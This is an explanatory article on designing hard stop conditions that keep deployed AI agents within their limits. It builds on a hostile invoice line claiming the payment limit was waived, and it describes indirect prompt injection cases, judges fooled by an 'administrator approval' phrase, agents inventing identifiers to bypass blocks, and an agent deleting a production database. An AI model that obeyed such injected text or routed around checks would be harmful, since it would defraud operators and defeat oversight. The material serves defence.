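# Hard stop conditions for deployed AI agents that retrieved content cannot override

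## How an agent comes to read instructions from strangers

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can take actions as well as answer questions. The model proposes an action, such as opening an email or paying a bill. The program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again to get the next action. Much of the text that an agent handles comes from strangers, some of whom write instructions into it.

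A stop condition is a stated condition under which the agent must stop working, such as a payment above a certain sum or too many actions in a row. It is a hard stop condition if a program outside the model decides when it applies, so nothing the agent reads can lift or prevent it. Operators need hard stop conditions because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of text.

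### One turn of the loop

An accounts-payable agent, for example, handles the bills a company receives. The program around the model, called the harness, gives the model three tools, which are functions it can request by name. One reads the invoice mailbox, another looks up suppliers in the finance system, and the third releases a payment. An accounts clerk asks the agent to process the morning's invoices.

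The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. At the start, this consists of the company's standing instructions, the descriptions of the three tools and the clerk's request. The model then produces a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with, in this case the mailbox tool and the folder to open. This text has no effect until the harness parses it and queries the mailbox with the company's credentials. The harness appends the full text of every new invoice to the context, then calls the model again on the longer context. The next output might request a supplier lookup, and the one after that a payment.

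OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the company sets out how its models should behave, contains the same cycle. A tool's response joins the conversation as a new message and the model runs again, until it generates a message with a flag that ends its turn. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on defending agents against hostile text, put the cycle into symbols. Leaving the operator's fixed instructions out of the notation, they write the context at step $t$ as

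$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ the agent's earlier actions and $O_{1:t-1}$ its earlier observations, which is to say everything that the tools have returned. The model then draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the whole of it, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. If the action contains no tool call, the loop ends.

The clerk's request and the text of a stranger's invoice are therefore inputs to the same function, and the formula has no term that ranks one above the other. The bare loop carries out every tool call the model proposes and stops only when the model stops proposing them.

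However, proposing an action and carrying it out are separate steps. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models the agent as three functions. The language model maps a context to a proposed action, while the harness updates the context and commits the effects to the outside world. The model in the accounts department never deals with the bank directly. Ordinary software that the company controls always sits between its proposal and the payment.

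### Who may give the agent orders

Three parties put text into the agent's context during a run, which is one execution of the agent from receiving a task to ending. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and answers for its limits. Here it is the company, acting through its finance department. The user is the clerk. The third party is whoever wrote the retrieved content, which is text the agent obtains while it works, such as emails, web pages, files and tool results. For an invoice mailbox, that could be anyone who knows the address.

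The operator gives the agent orders in its standing instructions and authorises the user to give further orders within them. It has not authorised the sender of an invoice to give any orders, and it wants the agent to treat the invoice as evidence of what the supplier thinks it is owed.

AI companies divide the parties in much the same way. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then instructions from developers (those who build on its models, called operators here), then instructions from users. Tool outputs and quoted text come last, labeled "No Authority", unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some authority to them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses "principals" for the parties whose instructions should carry weight, which are Anthropic, operators and users. It classes documents, search results and tool results as "conversational inputs" and treats any instructions in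 them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but should not simply carry them out.

Both companies train their models towards these rankings, but OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals. An operator can learn from either text how the model should treat a stranger's instruction, but can't assume that the model will always comply.

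Who wrote a text matters more than how it reached the agent. Zhang and colleagues trust the harness, the tool wrappers and the operator's policy, but they distrust emails, shared documents, database records and stored notes that originate outside, even when a legitimate tool fetches them. A company's mailbox tool can work correctly and still return a message written by a fraudster.

### Indirect prompt injection

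In early attacks on language models, the user typed prompts designed to make the model drop its instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described an attacker who puts instructions in a web page, an email or a code file that the model is likely to retrieve, and never interacts with the model directly. They called this indirect prompt injection.

The researchers ran some of their demonstrations on a mock assistant built on GPT-4, with tools for search, email, an address book and a simple memory, all of which returned prepared content. In one, an incoming email carried instructions that led the assistant to read the address book and send the same instructions to the people in it, spreading like a computer worm. In another, the injected text led the assistant to save part of the attack in its memory. The researchers then reset the assistant, and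 it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the previous conversation, when it retrieved the saved text and the attack resumed.

They also tested Bing Chat, a commercial product that could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. They hid instructions in the page's HTML comments, which a human visitor does not see. One set told the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but specified no technique. In a sample session, Bing Chat made small talk about the user's work, asked about pen names and eventually offered a link with the name encoded in it. At the time, Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed a known type of hostile prompt, but not when the same sort of prompt came from a page.

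These demonstrations used models from early 2023 and reported no success rates, so they are poor evidence of how often the same wording would work on a current model. Their underlying observation, that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, has held up much better. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models still enforce no security boundary between the two inside a prompt. He compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can permanently prevent that attack with parameterised queries, because a database engine processes commands and stored values differently and can refuse to run a value as a command. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it predicts the next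 token, a small unit of text, from all the tokens so far. David C thinks it quite possible that no complete fix will ever exist.

In the threat model of He and colleagues, the attacker can only plant text in what the tools return, and cannot change the user's request, the operator's instructions or the model's weights. The text doesn't need a telltale phrase such as "ignore previous instructions". One of their examples is a note written like an office policy, under which someone must collect the messages from all Slack channels after a new colleague joins and send them to an outside address "as part of our audit framework". Because such a note resembles ordinary office work, a filter that looks for attacks can miss it, and this one got past a purpose-built detector.

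### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the output overwrite the billing records.

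According to Hardy, the fault arose because the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It wrote statistics on the company's authority and debugging output on the customer's, but could not specify to the operating system which authority it was using. Checking for the forbidden file name would not have helped much, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and somebody would have had to revise the compiler for each new one. The engineers first added a system call that let a program pick one of its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would supply a token for the debugging file, and could not direct output to the billing file without a token for it.

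An agent that reads invoices and releases payments is a deputy in Hardy's sense. It holds the company's authority to pay, it reads text from people who have no such authority, and its request to the bank looks the same whether the company or an outsider prompted it. Joint guidance on AI agents from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies describes a very similar scenario, which is hypothetical but requires no new techniques. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alarms and look legitimate in the audit logs because they run under the agent's trusted identity.

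A language model's confusion is harder to fix than that of Hardy's compiler. The compiler was a fixed program, so once its programmers could express which authority a request relied on, it would do so correctly every time. A model's choice of action depends on the text it has received, including the attacker's. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that some confusion will remain. For a system with tools, he puts the possible damage at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them. An accounts department that took this literally would choose limits for its payment tool as if everyone who can email the department could use the tool directly.

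### An invoice for 48,000 euros

The operator of the accounts-payable agent has set four limits. No single payment may exceed 5,000 euros. Total payments in a day may not exceed 20,000 euros, because the first limit alone would allow ten payments of 4,800 euros. Money may go only to payees on the finance system's list. No run may use more than 40 tool calls, so an agent that goes off task or repeats itself cannot continue indefinitely.

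One morning the mailbox contains an invoice much like the others, except that its author has written beneath the bank details that the finance director has waived the payment limit and that 48,000 euros must go to a new account.

The payment would be more than nine times the single-payment limit and more than twice the daily limit, and the account is not on the list. The limit on tool calls is the only one that would not stop the payment, because reading the mailbox, looking up the supplier and releasing the money can take as few as three calls.

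The line contains no code and no attempt to cancel earlier instructions. Finance directors do waive limits and suppliers do change banks, so a new clerk might believe it. The company would want the line to have no effect even if it were true, because a director has better ways to raise a limit than through someone else's invoice.

The company also can't solve the problem by keeping invoices away from the model or removing the payment tool, because the amount, due date and reference number all come from the supplier, and the agent's job is to pay. Attacks that only change the arguments of a tool already in use are harder to stop, according to He and colleagues, than attacks that need a tool the task would never have called for. The line on the invoice is the harder kind of attack because the agent was already going to release a payment, and the line changes the sum and the recipient.

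The model may well ignore the line or point it out to the clerk. But with slightly different wording, the same model may propose the payment, and a harness that only runs the loop will release it. What conditions would prevent that line from affecting the limits?

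## What makes a stop condition hard

A program outside the model could compare each proposed payment with limits that neither the model nor a supplier can change, and end the run when a payment breaks one. The line on the invoice could not then affect the limits. Companies have other safeguards against the same fraud, and several might well stop the 48,000-euro payment, but they differ from a hard stop condition in what the decision depends on or in what the agent can do afterwards.

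### How similar safeguards handle the invoice

A model's refusal can change with the wording of the line, so it is not a hard stop. If the company wrote "never pay more than 5,000 euros" into the standing instructions, the model could weigh that guideline against the line about the finance director, but nothing outside the model would compare 48,000 with 5,000. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) cites a security framework that places such policies in the model's context. The framework's designers acknowledge that a model may misread the policies or follow them only in part.

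A text classifier is a separate program, often itself a model, that reads the invoice and estimates how likely it is to contain an attack. The harness can end the run if this score passes a threshold. The agent's model cannot influence the score, but the invoice's author can, because the score depends on the wording.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, distinguishes halting a run from blocking a single action. An operator can write a script, or "hook", that the harness runs before each tool call. If the hook sets "continue" to false, the agent stops processing altogether. If it returns a "block" decision, the harness refuses only that call and gives the model feedback. The model can then adjust its approach, according to Anthropic's guide to hooks.

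Telling the model why an action was blocked helps when a coding agent has tried to edit a protected file. But in an accounts department, a model told that 48,000 euros is too much may propose 4,800 instead. The payee check would still block a payment to a new account, but if the fraudster were already on the payee list, four payments of 4,800 euros would go through, 19,200 euros in all, before the daily limit blocked the fifth.

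An agent blocked from one unsafe action may find another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which agents found other unsafe routes after a safety check had blocked a direct violation. Some invented user identifiers to get past authentication. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran a small agent on 389 test tasks with and without a second model that could block its actions. With a strict blocking model, 34 attacks succeeded only without the blocker and 5 succeeded only with it. With a more lenient one, the figures were 29 and 22, a difference that could be chance. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the blocker as evidence that blocking changes what an agent does next.

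An approval step gives the decision to a person. The harness pauses, shows the clerk the payment and releases it if the clerk agrees. A careful clerk would ask about the new account, but a busy one may approve the payment in the belief that the finance director has waived the limit, especially if the model's summary repeats that claim.

A kill switch ends the run only after someone notices the problem and presses it, and the fraudulent payment would probably be gone by then. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* also raises the question of who has the authority to press it, the software vendor or the customer's head of IT. Two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to halt them. A company would still want such a switch alongside its stop conditions, because a person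 can react to problems nobody anticipated.

### A run as a sequence of events

The theory of program monitors describes more exactly what a stop condition can do. It treats a run as a sequence of events. For the accounts-payable agent, these are the tool calls that the harness carries out, such as reading the mailbox, looking up a supplier, and paying that supplier 4,000 euros.

A stop condition is then a set $B$ of finite sequences at which the run must end. For the single-payment limit, $B$ contains every sequence with a payment above 5,000 euros. For the limit on tool calls, it contains every sequence of more than 40 calls. If $\sigma$ is the sequence so far and the model proposes action $a$, the monitor looks at the sequence that would result:

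$$\sigma a \in B \;\Rightarrow\; \text{halt before } a \text{ takes effect}$$

To enforce the daily limit, the monitor can store just the day's total $s$ instead of the whole sequence, and halt on a payment of $x$ euros if $s + x > 20{,}000$. The total has to carry over between runs, or the agent could spend another 20,000 euros each time it restarted. Ray analyses a very similar rule, a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, and shows that a program can enforce it with one counter per recipient per day, as long as a trusted clock supplies the date.

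### Schneider's theorem

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch another program's steps and terminate the program before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. Schneider derived three constraints from these limits.

The monitor sees only one run, so the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails on its own. The run may end at any moment, so the monitor cannot let it break the policy in the hope that later steps will put things right. If a finite run fails the test, every continuation of it must therefore fail too. Finally, the monitor has to act at some particular step, so a run that fails must already have failed after finitely many steps. If $\hat P(\sigma)$ means that run $\sigma$ passes, and $\sigma[..i]$ is its first $i$ steps, the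 last two constraints are

$$\neg\hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma\;\neg\hat P(\tau\sigma) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i\;\neg\hat P(\sigma[..i])$$

Policies that meet all three constraints are safety properties, which have the form "this never happens". Safety properties are the only policies a monitor can enforce just by watching and terminating.

"No payment exceeds 5,000 euros" is a safety property, because once a larger payment has gone out, no later event can undo the violation. "The supplier is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because the next event could always be the payment, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Halting the agent would only ensure that it never pays. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller might do except provide the service, but it can't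 make the seller act.

A deadline does not let a monitor ensure that a required action happens. "The supplier is paid within 30 days" is a safety property, since any violation happens at a definite time, but a monitor cannot enforce this rule because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider points out that a monitor could enforce a similar rule that counted program steps instead of elapsed time, because it can prevent the program from taking another step. If the agent had to pay within 40 steps, the monitor could halt the run just before the fortieth, which would avoid breaking the rule but leave the supplier unpaid.

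The theorem also implies that monitors running side by side enforce all their policies together, because any one of them can end the run. An operator can therefore add a limit without weakening the others. Halting too often also never violates a safety property. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker note in *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002) that a monitor halting on every input enforces any policy that permits doing nothing. Such a monitor would protect the company's money but prevent the agent from paying any invoices.

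### Monitors that edit

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four kinds of monitor. The least capable, a truncation automaton, can only end the run. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can both drop and add them. A good monitor of any kind should be sound, meaning that every sequence of actions it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the policy.

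An edit automaton is more powerful than a monitor that can only halt, because it can delay actions. Suppose the company requires a ledger entry for every payment, and the model always proposes the payment first. A monitor that can only halt must either release the payment with no guarantee that the entry will follow, or stop a run that might have complied. An edit automaton can hold the payment, let the program continue as if it had gone through, and release both actions only when the ledger entry arrives.

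*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) proves that halting monitors enforce exactly the safety properties that a program can compute and that permit an empty run. Edit automata can also enforce "infinite renewal" properties, under which an endless run is acceptable if and only if it is in an acceptable state infinitely often. The ledger rule is one of these if the agent settles each payment before it starts another. This advantage depends on the monitor being allowed to delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues had shown earlier that even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties if it must pass on each action of a valid run before it considers the next, and the program may do anything in any order.

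A monitor can't postpone some actions until it has decided whether to allow them, because the program needs their real results to continue. A reply to an email arrives only if the email was sent, and the accounts-payable agent can't process an invoice until the mailbox tool has fetched it. Delay is easier when the effects stay on one computer. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command of a coding agent in a disposable layer over the file system and intercepts its network requests, then commits or discards the effects after a policy check. A bank transfer can't be tried out and discarded in this way. Ray shows that a program which must decide on each irreversible payment as the agent proposes it cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", although an edit automaton could.

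Bauer and colleagues observe that editing monitors are also harder to combine, because one may insert an action that another forbids. A monitor that can insert payments needs the authority to pay, so the company would have a second deputy to guard against misuse.

The largest difference for an AI agent is that a halt prevents any further action, while suppressing one action gives the model another turn with the attacker's text still in its context. Schneider considered notifying the program of a violation so that it could try a different step, and found that this would not let a monitor enforce any more policies. When an agent is under attack, notifying it also gives the attacker more attempts. *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing rules that apply while an agent runs, lets an operator choose between ending the run, asking the user, carrying out a predefined action and having the model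 reconsider its plan. Only ending the run is a halt, and the last option returns the decision to the model.

### Four tests

None of these works defines a hard stop condition for AI agents, but together they support a working definition. A stop condition is hard if it passes four tests:

1. A program outside the model makes the decision before the action takes effect.
2. For the same proposed actions and the same trusted records, changing the retrieved text cannot turn "stop" into "continue".
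3. A failed check counts as a stop.
4. Only an authorised person can restart the run.

A monitor can stop an action only if it intervenes before the action happens. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's theory by separating actions that a monitor controls from actions that it can only observe. A program that reads the company's bank statement every evening can observe payments but can't prevent them. The monitor must also cover every route to the same effect. If the agent could pay a supplier by emailing an instruction to the bank, a limit on the payment tool would miss that payment. Security engineers use the term reference monitor for a checkpoint that no action can bypass.

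The trusted records in the second test are the limits, the payee list, the day's total and any record, kept outside the model, of where a piece of data came from. Under this test, the decision to stop can't depend on wording at all, because an attacker could replace a wording that triggers the stop with one that doesn't.

An operator cannot confirm that a stop condition is independent of retrieved text by watching a run, because independence depends on what would have happened if the text had been different. Schneider explains that information-flow policies have the same difficulty, because whether one value influences another depends on other possible runs, which a monitor never observes. The operator has to establish independence through the monitor's design, most simply by giving it no retrieved text.

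The test holds the proposed actions fixed because retrieved text can still influence what the model proposes. If an invoice leads the model to pay a listed supplier 4,900 euros for goods that never arrived, the payment is within every limit unless the day's total is already too high. A hard stop condition restricts what an attacker can obtain through the agent, but catching fraud within the limits requires other controls.

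Checks can also fail to return an answer. Suppose the finance system is too slow to confirm whether an account is on the payee list. If the harness treated a missing answer as permission, an attacker who could not edit the list might still get an unlisted account accepted by overloading the system. In the prototype by Joshi and colleagues, every exception, timeout or missing rule produces a denial. The prototype then returns a message to the agent, so the denial only blocks the action. Under a stop condition, the harness would also have to end the run.

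The test on restarting has no counterpart in the classical theory, where a terminated program takes no more steps. A harness can start a new run within seconds, and an automatic retry would take the agent back to the same line in the same mailbox. Joshi and colleagues suggest how a company could recognise someone with the authority to make an exception. Their policy accepts credentials only from a named issuer, so a credential from anyone else has no effect, even if it describes its holder as a compliance officer. The prototype only matches the issuer's name and does not yet verify a cryptographic signature. A finished version of such a system could let a finance director waive a limit without letting a sentence on an invoice do the same.

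### A spending limit in a file the agent can edit

Suppose the harness checks every payment in code but reads the limit from a settings file in the agent's working folder, and the agent has a tool for editing files. The author of the invoice now writes that the limit in the settings file is out of date and should be 50,000 euros. The model proposes the edit, and the harness carries it out because the check applies only to payments. The model then proposes to pay 48,000 euros, and the code releases the money because the amount is below the new limit.

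The condition passes the test on timing because the check ran outside the model and before the payment. It fails on retrieved text because a file that the agent can edit is not a trusted record. A stranger can influence the file through the agent, and changing the figure from 5,000 to 50,000 turns "stop" into "continue" for the same payment. Schneider requires that the monitored program cannot write to the monitor's state or rules. Ligatti and colleagues conclude that a monitor cannot enforce any meaningful property if the program can corrupt the monitor's code or data. The limit does not have to be secret, though. Sistla and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole policy but can't alter it.

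The company can fix the condition by storing the limit where the agent's credentials don't let it write. Reading the file once at the start of each run would not be enough, because the agent's edit would take effect in the next run. The same weakness can appear after deployment even if nobody changes the limits. For example, if the company gives the agent a tool for registering new suppliers, the agent can edit the payee list, and the payee limit is no longer hard.

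### A model that judges whether an email "looks fraudulent"

The company might instead ask a second model to read each email and the agent's proposed payment. If the second model judges that the email looks fraudulent, the harness ends the run. The operator can place this judge outside the agent's model, treat a timeout as a stop and require an authorised person to restart. The condition still fails the test on retrieved text because the judge's answer depends on the email's text.

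Ray added a 16-token phrase about an administrator's prior approval to the text that each of 11 judges read, and left the underlying request unchanged. For eight judges, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. For the other three, the change was too uncertain to count as an effect. The phrase is similar to the line about the finance director, which its author could have written without any knowledge of AI. Ray's judges scored short instructions rather than whole emails, so the figures may not carry over to invoices or to stronger judges. But a stronger judge would still base its answer on text that the attacker controls.

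A stricter threshold can reduce missed violations, but at the expense of blocking too many harmless requests. When Ray set thresholds to limit missed violations to 5 per cent, all 23 judges in a wider comparison blocked everything. At a target of 10 per cent, one of them missed only 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of harmless requests.

A judge that saw only the proposed payment and the trusted records would be a better candidate. Even then, the payment may include a reference that the supplier wrote, and a fraudster could put the same phrase there. A monitor that compares amounts and account numbers is much harder to manipulate with text.

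The judge is still useful because it may catch a fraudulent invoice for 4,900 euros that no limit would stop. It can run alongside the limits, with the harness ending the run if either triggers a stop, so an attacker who fools the judge is still bound by the limits. The operator must not let the judge's approval waive a limit, because then the author of an invoice could get past the limit by making the invoice convincing.

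## How operators write stop conditions before deployment

Operators usually start with a rule too vague for a program to check. A finance department might start with "do not pay suspicious invoices", and someone must then replace "suspicious" with facts that a program can look up. The accounts staff might say that they worry about bank accounts the company has never paid, unusually large sums, and goods that nobody remembers ordering. A programmer can then write code to check whether the account number in the proposed payment is on the payee list, whether the amount exceeds 5,000 euros, and whether the finance system contains the purchase order.

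For every test, the operator must decide which action triggers it, which fact the program checks, and where that fact comes from. The source is easy to get wrong. An invoice may include a purchase order number, for example, but only the finance system can confirm that the company placed the order.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, sorts policies for AI systems by how precise their definitions are and how firmly a mechanism can enforce them. A list of forbidden words is strictly defined, while "prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy. Hard enforcement is deterministic, and soft enforcement relies on a model that may err. Baracaldo recommends hard enforcement wherever the definition allows it. For a fuzzy aim, such as keeping a chatbot from flattering its users, soft enforcement is the best available. An operator can also combine the two, such as by running a word list alongside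 a trained classifier.

Baracaldo warns against pairing a strict policy with soft enforcement, which she calls "Pretty Please" when it amounts to asking the model to comply. She describes a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to make any changes. That rule was exact, and access controls on the database could have enforced it. Baracaldo built her framework from a survey of existing tools and did not measure how often each pairing fails, so operators can use it to choose a mechanism but not to predict how well the mechanism will work.

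### What each kind of condition needs to know

Operators also need to specify what happens when each condition is breached. Halting the agent is appropriate when the breach suggests that hostile text has influenced the model, or when the model could get around a block by trying again. Blocking the action is enough when the breach probably has an ordinary cause and a second attempt can do no harm.

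The simplest stop condition is to withhold a tool. To enforce it, the harness needs only the names of the tools it offers. The accounts-payable agent has no tool for adding payees, so a call to one has no effect. Blocking the call is enough, since the model may have got a tool's name wrong. The company can't withhold the payment tool, though. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared its system of permissions for tool calls with a filter that removes every tool a task does not seem to need. The filter interfered more with ordinary tasks and let more attacks through, because it could only remove a tool or leave it unrestricted.

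To check a limit on one action, the program needs the arguments of the proposed call and the limit itself. If the limit is "no more than 5,000 euros", the program must either convert currencies or accept only euros, because a payment of 4,900 pounds is worth more than 5,000 euros. It should also reject negative amounts, which would reduce the day's total and make room for more payments. If a proposed call breaches the limit, the program should halt the run so that the model cannot try again with a smaller sum.

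Honest suppliers also send large invoices. To keep these from ending runs, the company can state the limits in the agent's instructions and ask it to leave larger invoices for the clerk. Baracaldo has no objection to such guidance as long as nobody mistakes it for enforcement. The guidance also makes a breach more informative, because an agent that proposes 48,000 euros despite these instructions has gone wrong somehow, which is a good reason to stop it.

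Running totals of money, steps or time must be stored where the model cannot edit them. If two runs share the daily limit, each might see that the company has spent 15,000 euros and release another 4,000, bringing the total to 23,000. The harness should therefore reserve the sum before it contacts the bank, and cancel the reservation only if the bank confirms that the payment failed. A clock detects a tool call that never returns, which a step count would miss. Once a run has used up its steps or time, any further action would break the limit, so the harness should halt the run. It should also halt the run if a payment would exceed the daily limit, so that the agent cannot try again with a smaller amount.

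The harness needs a trusted list of permitted targets, with an identifier that is unique to each one. *AgentSpec* opens with a user who asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob, meaning his son, when a friend or a new employee might have the same name. The payee list should therefore contain account numbers as well as names. A list of permitted accounts is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a fraudster can always open a new account. A payment to an unlisted account should halt the run, since redirecting money is the usual aim of a false invoice.

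Some conditions depend on the state of the organisation. For example, an organisation might temporarily forbid changes to its systems (a change freeze), or its finance department might freeze payments while it investigates a break-in to its mailbox. A proposed payment contains no sign of the freeze, so the harness has to check a record that the finance department keeps. It should check before every payment, in case a freeze begins during a run. Joshi and colleagues cite national cybersecurity agencies that similarly recommend evaluating policy at each tool call instead of once at startup. A freeze should halt the run because every later payment would fail the same check.

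### Stopping when required information is missing

An agent may also lack something it needs to act properly. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that most benchmarks encourage agents to guess in this situation, because a correct guess scores as well as checking, while pausing to ask may score nothing. They propose "informed abstention", in which the harness blocks the next tool call without halting the run, specifies what is missing and selects a way to recover.

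The paper distinguishes three kinds of gap. In a specification gap, the call lacks a required detail. Asked to "give Sarah a $500 bonus", an agent in the paper's tests finds two employees called Sarah and no reason for the bonus, so the harness should ask which Sarah is meant and what the bonus is for. In a verification gap, the agent can't confirm a fact it relies on, such as whether a server has restarted. It should make one limited check and hand the matter to a person if that fails. In an authority gap, nobody has approved the specific action, so the agent should describe what it is about to do and wait for explicit approval.

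The paper tests the idea on 144 scenarios about personnel records and server administration, which a model expanded from 24 written by the two researchers. In 120 of these something was missing, and in the other 24 the user had supplied it. Seven models ran the scenarios under three conditions: without guidance on pausing, with guidance in the prompt, and with checks that the harness ran before each tool call. Without guidance, they stopped in 51 to 80 per cent of the hazardous scenarios, depending on the model. With the harness checks, the range was 87.5 to 91 per cent. The paper attributes the remaining cases to models that declined in their own words and never called a tool, so the harness had nothing to block.

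The harness checks also let 75 to 92 per cent of the authorised tasks go ahead. Guidance in the prompt had much less predictable effects. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised tasks without guidance and only 1 with it, because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. The comparison between prompt and harness is not quite fair, because the prompt used with the harness checks also told the agent not to ask again once the user had confirmed, which may account for some of the improvement. The study did not cover financial transactions, and its approval check relies on a second language model, so it would not be a hard stop condition.

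A program can check exactly for missing details by comparing the call with the tool's required arguments. But a model may invent a value to fill the gap, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note from earlier research. The accounts-payable harness should therefore look up the purchase order number in the finance system and confirm that the order belongs to the supplier. If the number is missing or wrong, the harness should block the payment and ask the clerk. It should not accept a number that the model then finds in the mailbox, because the fraudster could have put it there.

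### The accounts-payable policy

The company can now write its four original limits and the conditions it has added as a policy that both an accountant and a programmer can read.

| Rule | Trigger | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Any tool call | The tool is not the mailbox reader, the supplier lookup or the payment tool | Block |
| Single payment | Proposed payment | The amount is not in euros, is zero or less, or is above 5,000 | Halt |
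| Daily total | Proposed payment | This payment plus all payments made or reserved today exceeds 20,000 euros | Halt |
| Payee | Proposed payment | The account number is not on the finance system's payee list | Halt |
| Freeze | Proposed payment | The finance department has frozen payments | Halt |
| Purchase order | Proposed payment | The finance system has no open order with this number for this supplier | Block and ask the clerk; halt on a second failure for the same invoice |
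| Length of run | Any tool call | The run has already made 40 tool calls | Halt |
| Failed check | Any check above | The check returns an error or no answer in time | Halt |

The harness tests every rule that applies, and a halt takes precedence over a block. The purchase order rule allows only one more attempt because a model with unlimited attempts could guess order numbers until it found a real one.

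The 48,000-euro invoice probably breaks the purchase order rule as well as the original limits, and none of the tests in the table depends on the line about the finance director.

### AgentSpec, Progent and AgenticRei

A program needs the same rules in a formal language. Three research projects have each designed one for agents. The languages differ in what happens when no rule covers an action and in how much information a rule can use.

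A rule in *AgentSpec* closely resembles a row of the table. It names a trigger, one or more predicates (functions that return true or false), and an enforcement. The single-payment limit would look like this:

```
rule @single_payment_limit
trigger
    ReleasePayment
check
    amount_not_permitted
enforce
    stop
end
```

A programmer writes the function `amount_not_permitted` in Python to compare the amount with 5,000 euros. The function can add up the payments within a run because it can read the run's earlier steps, but a daily total also needs a record that lasts between runs. A rule takes effect only if all its predicates are true, so the payee limit needs its own rule. If no rule takes effect, the action goes ahead, so an operator who forgets the payee rule allows payments to anyone.

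The researchers tested the language on a coding agent, a household robot and a self-driving system. For the coding agent, they wrote 25 rules, one for each category of risk in a benchmark of 750 dangerous instructions. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. Most of the rules required a user's decision, and the researchers, acting as the user, let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless. The paper reports that the rules caught over 90 per cent of unsafe code, which matches these counts if we exclude two categories where the agent's code did not contain the relevant flaw.

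With rules in place, the robot completed none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The driving system obeyed the traffic rules in every run of eight scenarios. Evaluating the rules took a few milliseconds. These results are encouraging for risks the operator has foreseen, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers they then tested. They did not test whether an attacker could get around the rules.

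A policy in Progent is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, the same limit would be roughly:

```
forbid release_payment
when not (amount <= 5000)
fallback terminate execution
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows, so an operator who forgets a rule is more likely to hold up a legitimate payment than to release a fraudulent one. When Progent blocks a call, it can end the run, ask the user or return a message to the agent. It returns a message by default, so an operator who wants a halt has to choose that option. A condition can read only the arguments of the current call, so tracking a daily payment total requires a counter outside the policy language.

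Progent also distinguishes between generic policies, which people write and which stay fixed, and task policies, which a language model drafts for each task. It checks the generic policy first and applies the task policy only if the generic one neither allows nor forbids a call. The company should therefore write each limit as a "forbid" rule in the generic policy, because a task policy could allow a payment that the generic policy doesn't cover.

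In the main evaluation, GPT-4o served as the agent and also drafted the task policies, and Progent approved every change to them automatically. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places hostile instructions in emails, web pages and other tool results, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. But the researchers deliberately wrote no prohibitions by hand for the AgentDojo tests, so the figures mainly measure how well a model can draft a policy for a single task. A further test on ASB is a better guide to fixed limits, because it used rules written by people, and these stopped every attack. Progent does not address attacks that stay within what the task allows, such as persuading an agent to buy the attacker's product instead of an equally valid product.

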